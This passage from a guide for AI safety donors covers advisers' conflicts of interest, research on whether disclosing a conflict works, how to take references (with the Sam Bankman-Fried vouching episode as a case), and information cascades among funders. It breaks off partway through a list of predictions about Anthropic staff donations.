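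His ties didn't always lead to high ratings. He is a regrantor at Manifund but gives it medium confidence, and he has advised the Foresight Institute on a few grants but gives it low confidence.

### Ties that are easier to miss

Some advisers sell something to donors or need donations themselves. Mowshowitz lists the Effective Institutions Project both as an organisation that needs money for its own AI policy work and as an adviser to major donors, so anyone who asks it where to give is asking a possible recipient. The evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn a percentage of the money they attract, so they gain when donors use that system instead of another.

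A job that an adviser hopes to get can create a conflict of interest, as can a current or past one. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving Coefficient Giving, where he had worked since 2019 and led a research team, to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Nothing suggests that the move affected his work, but staff at a funder may have to judge groups that criticise a company they would like to join. Carlsmith disclosed his move once it was settled. Someone who is only thinking about applying has nothing to announce yet, so a donor will rarely hear about it without asking.

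Shares in an AI company can also bias an adviser. Mowshowitz encourages donors to exchange views with people they trust, especially employees of AI companies, whom he considers well placed to judge technical research. Many of these employees own shares in their company. Richard Ngo, whose account of his 2025 giving may influence other donors, sold some OpenAI shares that year.

How much an adviser's conflict of interest matters depends on what the donor asks. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of Anthropic shares. A law that cut the share price by 10% would cost them $200,000, ten times the donor's whole gift, so they aren't a neutral judge of a campaign for that law. The same shares are much less of a problem if the donor asks whether a mathematics lab does good work. Someone who has already put most of their shares into a donor-advised fund has less to lose personally, though they may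 still want the price to stay high so they can give more away.

### Would an adviser without ties know too little?

A common defence of conflicted advisers is that nobody else knows enough. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) tested the trade-off between reviewers' knowledge and their bias at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists score grant applications. She matched almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

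Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li avoided this by comparing applicants cited by permanent committee members, who serve for four years and have more influence, with applicants cited by temporary ones. Suppose two applicants come before the same committee. Two permanent members have cited the first, and two temporary members have cited the second. The applicants should be about equally good, but the first has more influential people close to her work.

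Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply with research that is nearly finished and publish it even if they don't get the grant. So she found the papers that matched each application and counted their citations, using only papers published too soon for the grant to have funded them.

For each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant's work, the applicant's chance of funding rose by 3.1%, as much as if the application had been a quarter of a standard deviation better. But the committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when permanent members knew the area. If the committees had treated close applicants like everyone else, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the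 published study, puts the loss at around 3%. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) describes the benefits of expertise as only "weakly" larger than the harm from bias.

So the defence is right about expertise, but only by a small margin, and Li measured a mild tie. A reviewer who has cited someone's papers doesn't lose a salary or a friend by rejecting that person. The committees also had dozens of members who could partly correct each other, while a donor may be listening to one person.

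Other research is mixed. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes a study that used more than 40,000 research abstracts to compare academic candidates with the committees judging them. Candidates whose research resembled a committee member's were more likely to succeed, regardless of the quality of their publications. But *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers closer to the subject were harsher. Closeness to a subject doesn't always produce favouritism, since experts may notice flaws that other people miss.

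An AI safety donor can often find an adviser who knows an organisation's work but has no stake in the organisation. A researcher who reads a lab's papers may understand them as well as a board member does. The board member knows more about the lab's finances, so it makes sense to ask the board member how much cash is left and the researcher whether the work is good. Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund see private budgets and plans in applications, so they don't need a job or a friend at the organisation to learn about them.

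### Why disclosure isn't enough

Advisers usually disclose a conflict of interest and leave the listener to adjust for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which this backfired. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

The 147 students who took part were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read one adviser's suggestion and made a guess. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one group with this conflict, the estimators read a notice about it in large, bold type directly under the advice.

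| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of the guesses | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators seemed to trust the advice less, but the average gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50, which could have been chance, while the advice rose by $4. The last average guess was very close to the jars' average value of $18.16 only because people tended to guess too low and the inflated advice pulled the average up, and the individual guesses were further from the truth.

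Cain then ran a similar experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. This time each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers wrote the disclosures by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,000.

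Cain suggests that advisers may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have warned the listener, and that they may exaggerate to offset the distrust they expect. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments, and Sunita Sah repeated the main one in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing. Sah found little or no effect on listeners' estimates, but when she combined her results with the original ones, listeners earned less with disclosure than without it.

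Several other experiments found that disclosure reduces bias, for instance when advisers can build a reputation or listeners can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Advisers knew roughly what the right answer was, and many gave an answer they knew to be wrong. Real advisers more often believe their own biased advice, and nobody can prove it wrong. (The article declares no conflicts of interest, although Cain is defending his own experiments.)

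Their argument fits AI safety well. Nobody will announce the true value of a grant to Lightcone at the end of a round, and there is no reason to think Mowshowitz is insincere. But the experiments differ from a donor's situation in two ways. The researchers forced advisers to disclose their conflicts, while Mowshowitz chose to, and people who volunteer this information may be more careful than average. The estimators also had only one adviser in each round, whereas a donor who learns about a conflict can ask someone else, which is much better than guessing how far to discount the advice. Deck and Tracy conclude in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

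Once an adviser has admitted a conflict of interest, turning down the advice can feel like an accusation, so people may follow advice they don't trust. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, calls this the burden of disclosure. Cain and Banker note that the pressure falls when people can decline quietly. A donor reading a blog post can close the page, but if a friend recommends their own project over dinner, the donor should wait until the next day to answer.

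In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated figures such as the size of the US population after seeing a number that was 50% too high or too low. Their estimates shifted towards that number, and warning them that somebody had chosen it to mislead them made no significant difference. It therefore helps to write down a rough opinion of a project before reading a conflicted adviser's view.

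### When a grantmaker steps aside

Funds also face conflicts of interest when a grantmaker's friend or colleague applies. One remedy is for that grantmaker to step aside, though how much this helps depends partly on how the fund makes decisions. Donors should ask for the fund's current written policy, including which ties count as conflicts and whether the fund discloses them to donors.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, a project's average score had to be above 2.9 for it to get funding. Suppose three managers gave a project +4, +3 and +2, and the +4 came from the applicant's friend. The average is 3.0, so the project gets the money. Without the friend's score, the average is 2.5 and it doesn't. But if the friend first persuades the third manager to raise the +2 to +3, the average is 3.0 even without the friend's score, so a rule that only stops the friend from voting wouldn't stop the friend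 from changing the outcome.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, each recommender directs a separate budget, so a good project can lose one supporter and still get its money. In the earlier example, Ana gave the invented testing lab all of its $60,000. If she had a conflict and couldn't fund the lab, Ben would find it unfunded at each of his turns and give it his whole $60,000. A lab that only Ana liked would get nothing. Recommenders can therefore step aside with fairly little harm to good projects, as long as someone without the tie knows the project well enough to judge it. Ana could still sway the others by what she says about the lab when the recommenders discuss the applicants.

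When someone at Coefficient Giving has a tie to an applicant, a colleague can take over the grant. That doesn't help with ties that many staff might share, such as having former colleagues at Anthropic.

Stepping aside from a grant decision is hardest for a Manifund regrantor, because there is no panel to take over. Ngo writes in *My 2025 donations so far* that he treated $100,000 of Manifund's money as an increase in his own donation budget. That is natural for money he can grant freely, but people often give their own money to friends' projects. A donor can check a regrantor's published reasons for any mention of a tie, though the regrantor may not think to mention a friendship.

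### A procedure for the donor

These steps should take less than an hour for each candidate, not counting the wait for replies.

1. **List the ties.** Read any disclosure, then look for the adviser's name on the organisation's staff and board pages. Use Trace to see whether the adviser's employer and the organisation have the same funder. Ask the adviser directly about friendships, job plans and shares in AI companies, since public pages rarely show these.
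2. **Ask what a negative verdict would cost the adviser.** If Mowshowitz turned against Lightcone, it could strain long friendships and his relationship with a site that carries his writing. A board member would have to admit that their own organisation was doing badly. A grantee might lose next year's income.
3. **Find one informed person without that tie.** They don't need to be free of all ties. A researcher at a competing lab may be biased too, but probably in the other direction. Ngo also donated to Lightcone in 2025, but a donor should ask about his ties before treating that as an outside opinion.
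4. **Discount the advice according to how often the adviser would say yes anyway.** Cain's dissertation has an extreme example from Wall Street, where banks wanted business from the companies their analysts rated. By the end of the 1990s, analysts were issuing about 50 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", so a "buy" meant very little.

Some invented numbers illustrate the fourth step. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is worth funding. A close friend of its director would recommend it 95% of the time if it were worth funding and 80% of the time if it weren't, so the friend's recommendation would raise the probability to only 54%. An informed person without the tie might recommend it 80% of the time if it were worth funding and 30% of the time if it weren't, so their recommendation would raise the probability to 73%. But if the friend advised against the lab, the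 probability would fall to 20%, because the friend would rarely advise against a lab worth funding.

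## Using personal networks and references

Most donors find an informed outsider through someone they know, and they often ask the outsider to assess a person. Vouching for someone means staking one's own reputation on that person's ability or honesty.

Suppose a researcher named Maya wants $20,000 to build a test for deceptive AI models. Her proposal can describe the test and the budget, but it is poor evidence of whether she exaggerates her results or tells funders promptly when an experiment fails. A former colleague who saw her lose two months of work to a bug could say how she behaves under pressure. But the same colleague may not know whether anyone would use the test or whether a large fund agreed last week to pay for it, and praise for Maya's brilliance doesn't answer either question.

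Judging people matters most when a project is too new to have results. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. It was then a side project run by students, with no permanent staff and five fellows in its first cohort. It now trains about 100 people at a time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes this grant and lists judging people among the main skills of the job, because a team may propose a sound plan that it can't carry out.

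### Where the field relies on vouching

Hazell, who recently left Coefficient Giving, guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. They advise each other on grant decisions, so one person's opinion of an applicant can reach several funders in a few conversations.

Some programmes accept only people someone has already vouched for. FAR.AI said on its *Grantmaking* page this year that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had limited capacity to evaluate applications. Coefficient Giving provided $12 million for the programme, and FAR.AI planned to add public calls for proposals. Nominations save a small team a lot of reading, but the team never assesses good researchers whom no nominator knows.

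Open applications can depend on contacts too. In the discussion of *EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022), one commenter praised EA Funds for asking applicants for references without requiring its managers to know the referees. Another was rejected twice by a programme that preferred referees its organiser knew, but couldn't tell whether that preference was the reason.

Donors at AI companies also rely on people they know. Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who now works at Anthropic, has written that many of its employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community. *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff* advises charities to win over the evaluators and donors these employees already trust, and lists a warm introduction as one thing that makes a charity easy to assess. Its writer advises donors for a living, and so benefits if donors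 follow trusted advisers.

### Funding what a donor knows first-hand

Mowshowitz thinks the best places to give are those where the donor has local knowledge, which helps avoid adverse selection. A donor who personally knows a good researcher may also know that the big funders have never heard of them, in which case the lack of funding is weak evidence about the quality of the work. The gift can also persuade other people to look at the researcher's work.

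He particularly likes unconditional grants to people who would do good work if they could stop worrying about money, including people who haven't asked for funding. At $5,000 a month, the hypothetical donor's $20,000 would support one person for four months.

His argument applies only when the donor knows the person well, for example from sharing an office for a year rather than from enjoying a conversation at a conference. Even then, it covers only part of the decision, because a donor can judge a friend's talent correctly and still be wrong about the friend's project.

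### Who gets left out, and what funders don't hear

People who have spent time in the cities where effective altruists gather are more likely to know someone who can vouch for them to a grantmaker, according to *Issues with centralised grantmaking*. The post compares grantmakers who have similar networks to two antivirus programs that detect the same 90% of viruses, so that running both is hardly safer than running one. Similarly, a donor whose friends all work in the same few Berkeley offices learns little more by asking several of them than by asking one.

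*EA is too reliant on personal connections* criticises grantmaking in which applicants may live in a group house with their evaluator, which it suggests is rare in physics. A commenter with experience of other foundations replied that most large philanthropy depends even more on connections, and that academic funders favour elite credentials instead. They added that in effective altruism a stranger can sometimes attract funding just by posting useful work online. The writer accepted that this might be true but still wanted less reliance on contacts. Neither had data, and whichever of them is right, talented people without contacts lose out.

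People are also less likely to give funders bad news about a friend, because they find it harder to notice the friend's faults and harder still to mention them to someone who controls the friend's income. Hazell found that people behave differently towards anyone who can direct money, and that a few try to mislead them, although this was much less of a problem than he had expected.

People known for giving can become fundraising targets. *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff* reports that employees of leading AI companies say they each get up to 20 cold emails a week from charities and wealth managers. It also describes a WhatsApp group where someone asked for recommendations to pass on to Anthropic employees, and everyone, including the writer, suggested their own project.

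Mowshowitz says that Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that other people would make his donation decisions. Tallinn could then truthfully tell people that pitching to him was pointless, and have normal conversations again. Someone with $20,000 to donate will attract far less attention, but can do something similar by deciding once a year, keeping the amount private, and telling friends when the decision is closed.

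### When three references are really one

In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 20 are good. An informed referee recommends 80% of the good projects and 40% of the rest, which comes to 16 good projects and 32 others. One favourable reference therefore raises the chance that a project is good from 20% to 33% (16 out of 48).

Each further favourable reference doubles the odds again, but only if the referee formed the opinion from their own evidence:

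| What the donor hears | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One favourable reference | 33% |
| Two independent favourable references | 50% |
| Three independent favourable references | 67% |
| Three favourable references that repeat one person's opinion | 33% |
| Three favourable references, with a 50% chance that they all repeat one opinion | 41% |
| One unfavourable reference | 8% |
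| Two favourable references and one unfavourable, all independent | 25% |

The 41% is much closer to 33% than to 67%. A weak project rarely impresses three people separately, but it can easily impress one person whose opinion two others then repeat. If a donor suspects copying, finding out where the opinions came from is more useful than collecting a fourth.

In the last row, one unfavourable reference almost cancels two favourable ones, because this referee criticises weak projects three times as often as good ones.

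### Vouching for Sam Bankman-Fried

In March 2022, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, texted Elon Musk, who was interested in buying Twitter. MacAskill offered to introduce FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Fortune (2022) reported that the texts suggested Bankman-Fried might put in $3 billion to $8 billion. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well".

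Bankman-Fried backed off after a phone call with Musk, according to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022). FTX collapsed that November, more than a million people lost money, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

MacAskill's answer covered Bankman-Fried's motives, but not whether he was honest or whether the money was his, which a business partner would also want to know. MacAskill had known him for about ten years, but not closely. He said in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) that they had met one to one about half a dozen times and had never spent time together as friends. MacAskill was also an unpaid adviser to Bankman-Fried's foundation.

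MacAskill had also heard warnings about Bankman-Fried, though none of a specific crime. In April 2018, four executives at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, asked Bankman-Fried to resign. He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 staff. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that at least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, and that the concerns included dishonesty. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept lower returns, but his summary doesn't mention dishonesty.

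By 2022, he writes, the warnings seemed out of date. Leading venture capital firms had invested in FTX. The investor he trusted most on the 2018 dispute had kept some money in Alameda, and people who had left the firm were trading on FTX. Most of these reassurances were not independent, because they depended on FTX seeming hugely successful. One commenter added that staying close to FTX also kept people close to its money, so their continued association was weak evidence that they trusted it.

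Negative information about Bankman-Fried was scattered. Jonas V, a commenter, told one person several concerns and later found that they had forgotten most of them. In November 2021, he had estimated a 10% yearly risk that FTX customers would lose money, though he expected hacking or bad investments, not fraud, and he lost some of his own savings. Others stayed silent to protect their careers. One person who did warn others told TIME that Bankman-Fried threatened critics by saying MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them.

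Better references might not have been enough. Everything MacAskill had heard about Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive who also pleaded guilty, suggested he was kind, thoughtful and honest. MacAskill now thinks pooling opinions of Bankman-Fried would have helped a bit, but knowing that FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer would have helped much more.

The law firm Mintz and the UK Charity Commission each investigated Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and had MacAskill on its board. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud, but Effective Ventures didn't publish the details. The Commission was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve conflicts of interest. According to *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective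 Ventures Foundation UK*, the Commission's inquiry covered assets, legal duties and governance, not whether MacAskill had good grounds to vouch for anyone.

Effective Ventures then replaced both of its boards and began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Its leadership doubted these checks would have exposed FTX, since the main tool mostly finds people already in legal trouble. Catching the fraud would probably have taken an expert audit.

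Effective altruists also disagreed about what MacAskill had committed himself to. In the discussion of *Will MacAskill's role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk*, some thought he had only put two people in touch. A critic pointed out that he had also told Musk how much money Bankman-Fried might contribute, and had vouched for him when asked. The critic was right to distinguish these from an introduction, because MacAskill could have introduced the two and told Musk that he couldn't speak for Bankman-Fried's finances.

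### Taking references

The donor has about two and a half hours for each candidate. Checking for conflicts of interest may take one hour, and three 20-minute conversations take another.

The project can suggest one of the three referees, but the donor should find the other two. When Effective Ventures chose new board members, it spoke to a referee each candidate had named and to former colleagues it had found independently. Good choices are a previous funder, a former manager and someone who left the project. At least one should come from a different office and social circle from the others.

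"Is she good?" invites a polite yes. These questions make it easier to say something negative:

- What did you see her do when a project was going badly?
- What wouldn't you put her in charge of?
- Who has stopped working with her, and why?
- Of the people you've seen do this job, how many were better?
- Would you give her $20,000 of your own money for this? If not, what would stop you?
- Who knows her well and thinks less of her than you do?

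The first question is about events because people can change their opinions for bad reasons. A former Alameda employee wrote after the collapse that, six months earlier, they would have described Bankman-Fried as miserable to work under but no worse than other successful businesspeople. Anything harsher would have felt like refusing to admit that they had been wrong about FTX. Someone who asked for this person's opinion in 2022 would have heard the mild description, but might have learned more by asking what happened in 2018.

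For each important claim, the donor should ask, "Did you see that yourself, or did somebody tell you?" If the person heard it from somebody else, the donor should ask who. For example, Manifund's list of grants shows that Joel Becker, in his note on Lyptus Research, names Nate Rush as one of the colleagues who influenced him, so a donor could speak to Rush directly.

People speak more freely when they know who will hear their answers, so the donor should tell referees this at the start and then keep to it. Removing a referee's name may not be enough to hide their identity, because in a small field a phrase like "someone who worked with you last spring" can identify a person. Dated private notes help prevent the kind of forgetting that Jonas V described. If a referee alleges something serious, such as theft, the donor should ask before the call ends whether they may pass it on, and to whom.

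The donor should also look for a second witness or a document before acting on an allegation, even if the accuser seems to have a grudge. Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder, was perhaps the loudest critic of Bankman-Fried in 2018. A person who heard about the warnings told TIME that some leaders distrusted her because of internal politics at her previous job.

A donor should ask the project itself who besides the founder can see the bank account and has to approve payments. A one-person project may have nobody, in which case the donor could ask whether a host charity can hold the money.

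### Without contacts in the field

A donor with no relevant contacts can ask the project for the names of a past funder and a former colleague, then write to both with two or three specific questions. The donor can also email people who have commented publicly on the project, since they have already shown they are willing to give an opinion. Work samples can replace part of a reference. Comparing a finished report with its plan shows whether the person delivered what they promised, though not how they treated colleagues.

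The donor can also pay in stages. Hazell notes that grantmakers sometimes make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones. In the invented example, the donor could give Maya $10,000 now and $10,000 once the first version of her test works, if she can start with half. If nobody outside the project can describe her work first-hand and she has no work to show, a fund is a better choice, because its managers may know people who have worked with her.

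## Telling independent agreement from herding

Suppose a donor finds that four funders have already backed a testing lab. If each evaluated the lab independently, the lab is probably good. If three of them were herding, meaning they gave because the first did, the donor has learned little more than the first funder's opinion.

Sensible people can herd without being lazy or afraid of standing out. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) show how this happens. In an information cascade, each person ignores their own evidence because earlier choices seem to outweigh it, and for that person this is the right decision.

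### How a cascade starts

Banerjee gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so she falls back on the 51% and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 eat at A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that.

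The model by Bikhchandani and colleagues fits donors more closely. Suppose the lab is equally likely to be good or bad, and each donor has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The donors decide one after another, see earlier choices but not the reasons for them, and toss a coin when the evidence is balanced.

1. The first donor follows their own signal.
2. The second donor can tell from this what the first one's signal was. If their own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it doesn't, they toss a coin.
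3. If the first two both gave, the third gives even with an unfavourable signal. The second gift is weaker evidence than the first, because it may have come from a coin toss, but the two gifts together still leave a 57% chance that the lab is good.
4. The fourth donor knows that the third would have given anyway, so the third gift tells them nothing. They are in the third donor's position and give too, as does everyone after them.
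5. If the first two made different choices, those cancel out, and the third donor starts again as if they were the first.

Suppose the lab is bad. The first donor has a 30% chance of getting a misleading signal and giving. If the first donor gives, the second has a 65% chance of giving too, made up of a 30% chance of a misleading signal and a 35% chance of a correct signal followed by a coin toss that favours giving. The first two donors therefore start a wrong herd 19.5% of the time. They start a correct one 59.5% of the time and split the other 21%, in which case the process restarts with the same odds. Wrong herds make up 19.5 out of every 79 herds, or about 25%. The arithmetic is the same for a good lab that everyone refuses.

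More donors barely help once they can see each other's choices:

| Number of donors | Chance that the last donor is wrong, having seen earlier choices | Chance that a majority is wrong if all judge separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 26% | 22% |
| 11 | 25% | 8% |
| 101 | 25% | Under 0.01% |

Three people who judge separately are more reliable than the last person in a queue of 101. Someone who sees ten gifts in a row and mistakes them for ten independent favourable signals would be 99.98% sure the lab is good, when they should be 75% sure.

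Small changes to the rules affect how often herds are wrong by a lot. If donors with balanced evidence followed their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the rate of wrong herds would fall from 25% to 16%. Those donors would be no worse off, since they were indifferent, and everyone after them would learn more.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a leader who is slightly better informed than everyone else can also make later people choose worse than a leader who is slightly less informed. If the first donor is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, everyone copies the first donor, so the herd is wrong 29% of the time. If the first donor is right 69% of the time, the second donor follows their own judgment, and the herd is wrong about 20% of the time.

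Cascades break easily because even a huge crowd may be relying on two people's judgement. Suppose someone publishes a critical report on the lab after 500 gifts, and such reports are right 65% of the time. The next donor with an unfavourable signal should now refuse to give, even though the report is less reliable than any single donor's signal. Herds that depend on money or on punishing dissenters are harder to break.

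### Do people really do this?

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. A random draw picked one of two possible states. Participants then took turns receiving a private signal and announcing a guess, having heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed, and Hung and Plott replicated the result in *Information Cascades*.

Later work suggests that people copy less than the theory predicts. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than rational updating did. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should*, combined 13 experiments. *The Wisdom Of Others* reports that these covered 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people. When following others was the better choice, most people didn't, and they lost money as a result. The average participant went against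 their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. For the third donor in the example, the odds are 1.3 to 1, so a typical participant would have refused to give.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) criticise Weizsäcker's method in a comment with the same title. But Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, also found that people gave their own information too much weight compared with other people's choices. Everybody in these experiments has a signal that is easy to interpret, whereas a donor looking at a mathematics lab may have no clear opinion to give too much weight to.

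*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) came closer to how people browse for charities. The researchers offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. One group saw only the names of songs and bands. The others were split among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

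In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than in the group that chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them at random. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that popularity influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If donors behave the same way, a list of past grants does most of its harm before they evaluate any proposals, by influencing which ones they read. A donor can partly avoid this by choosing a few proposals to read without checking how much each has raised.

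### How lead donors change other people's giving

In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List (2014) tested whether it matters who gave first. TechnoServe, a charity that helps poor farmers and entrepreneurs, wrote to 61,483 people who had given to other charities but never to it. Every letter offered to add $2 to each dollar donated. Half the letters said the money came from the Gates Foundation, and the other half didn't name the donor.

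Naming the foundation increased the chance of a gift by 26% and the average amount raised per letter by 51%, from about 23 cents to 35 cents. The effect was nearly four times as large among people who had supported other poverty charities, who were probably more familiar with the foundation's work. It also lasted after the matching offer ended. That suggests people took the foundation's support as a sign of quality, although Karlan and List don't rule out other explanations.

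A large early gift can also attract money even if it gives donors no information about quality. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households in Florida to raise money for computers at a new university research centre. They told a third of the households that the centre already had 10% of the $3,000 needed for a computer, a third that it had 33%, and a third that it had 67%. The 67% group gave $3,260 in total, compared with $581 from the 10% group. More of them gave (8.2% against 3.7%), and their average gift was larger ($39.87 against $15.42).

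The letters didn't name anyone who had provided the first money. List and Lucking-Reiley were testing a theory that early money helps because a project needs a minimum sum to go ahead. Once $2,000 is in hand, a small gift is more likely to help complete the purchase. A donor who gives for this reason isn't copying other donors' judgement. A researcher who needs $30,000 to leave a job is a better prospect once somebody else has promised $10,000, even if that person knows nothing about the research.

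Fame isn't necessary either. For *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2010) sent letters to 14,000 regular visitors to the Bavarian State Opera. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Alternative Fundraising Schemes on Charitable Giving in Germany*, the best approach was to announce a large gift from an anonymous donor without using it to match other donations.

These experiments show that earlier gifts attract more money. They don't test whether the charities deserved it.

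### How well AI safety fits the model

Nobody seems to have measured herding among AI safety donors, so the argument that it happens relies on anecdotes and on how the field is organised.

Coefficient Giving provides far more funding than any other funder. One funder can spend a great deal on its own opinion without anyone copying it, so this concentration isn't the same as herding. But small donors can see Coefficient Giving's grants, often can't see its full reasoning, and reasonably assume it knows more than they do. In the model, those conditions favor a cascade.

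abrahamrowe (2025), in *On deference to funders*, describes what this can look like from inside organisations in effective altruism. One changed its strategy after receiving perhaps three sentences of feedback from a funder. Leaders of two organisations told him that they had moved heavily towards a funder's position without fully understanding the argument for it. In another case, a major grantmaker relied mainly on a second funder's opinions when it evaluated projects. Those projects achieved nothing, for reasons that he says were obvious to insiders beforehand.

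The essay's examples are anonymous. The writer has worked in animal advocacy, and he asks readers to treat the essay as an unfinished draft in which he has very little confidence. He also lists good reasons to listen to funders, such as their ability to compare many projects.

Some of what he describes may be obedience rather than herding. Ozzie Gooen, a commenter, thought that Coefficient Giving's power explained much of the deference. An organisation that gets half its income from one funder has to care what that funder wants, even if it thinks the funder is wrong. Another commenter, Jason, replied that acting on a funder's wishes is different from believing its arguments, but that people tend to talk themselves into believing in the work they are paid to do. He also worried that deferring to the funder counts its opinion twice, because its views already determine which projects exist and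 which ideas people discuss.

Nick Laing, who runs an organisation that gets only a minority of its funding from effective altruists, found the stories bizarre and said he could hardly imagine deferring to a funder. He added that large charities elsewhere change direction to follow new funding, which suggests the problem isn't unique to effective altruism.

AI safety also differs from the model in ways that should weaken cascades. Grantmakers talk to each other about their reasons, so a good objection can spread too. They also choose how much to give. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that people usually converge on the right answer when they can choose from a continuous range instead of yes or no. A $50,000 grant from a funder that could easily have given $500,000 may therefore signal doubt.

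The value of giving to a project also falls as others give to it. In the model, a project is worth the same to the hundredth donor as to the first, but in practice a lab that has met its funding target gains little from another $20,000. Donors who account for this, as Ben did in the S-process example, spread their donations across projects instead of herding.

Public grant records alone can't show whether funders judged independently or copied each other, because good projects attract several funders even when nobody copies. Suppose two funders agree on 90% of projects. One may be following the other, or each may judge independently and be right about 95% of the time. The second explanation seems optimistic given how little the health reviewers in the American study agreed, but the records can't rule it out.

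Better data would include:

- each funder's score before and after it learned what others thought, with dates
- the projects it rejected, as well as those it funded
- whom it consulted, and what it checked itself
- how the projects turned out, judged by people who didn't know who had funded them.

An experiment would be better still, in which grantmaking.ai hid other reviewers' scores from a random half of its reviewers and showed them to the rest. If the reviewers who saw the scores agreed much more often, the extra agreement would be due to influence. Somebody would still have to check how the projects turned out to find out whether that influence helped.

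### Will AI company staff all give to the same places?

In 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the company's staff would make similar donations without anyone organising it. They read the same news, have many of the same friends and advisers, and own shares in the same company. The writer expected their money to favour groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business, such as those that test models, over groups that want to stop it from building them. Some employees could disagree, as long as enough agreed to affect what gets funded.

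The writer made three predictions for the next five years:

1. Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
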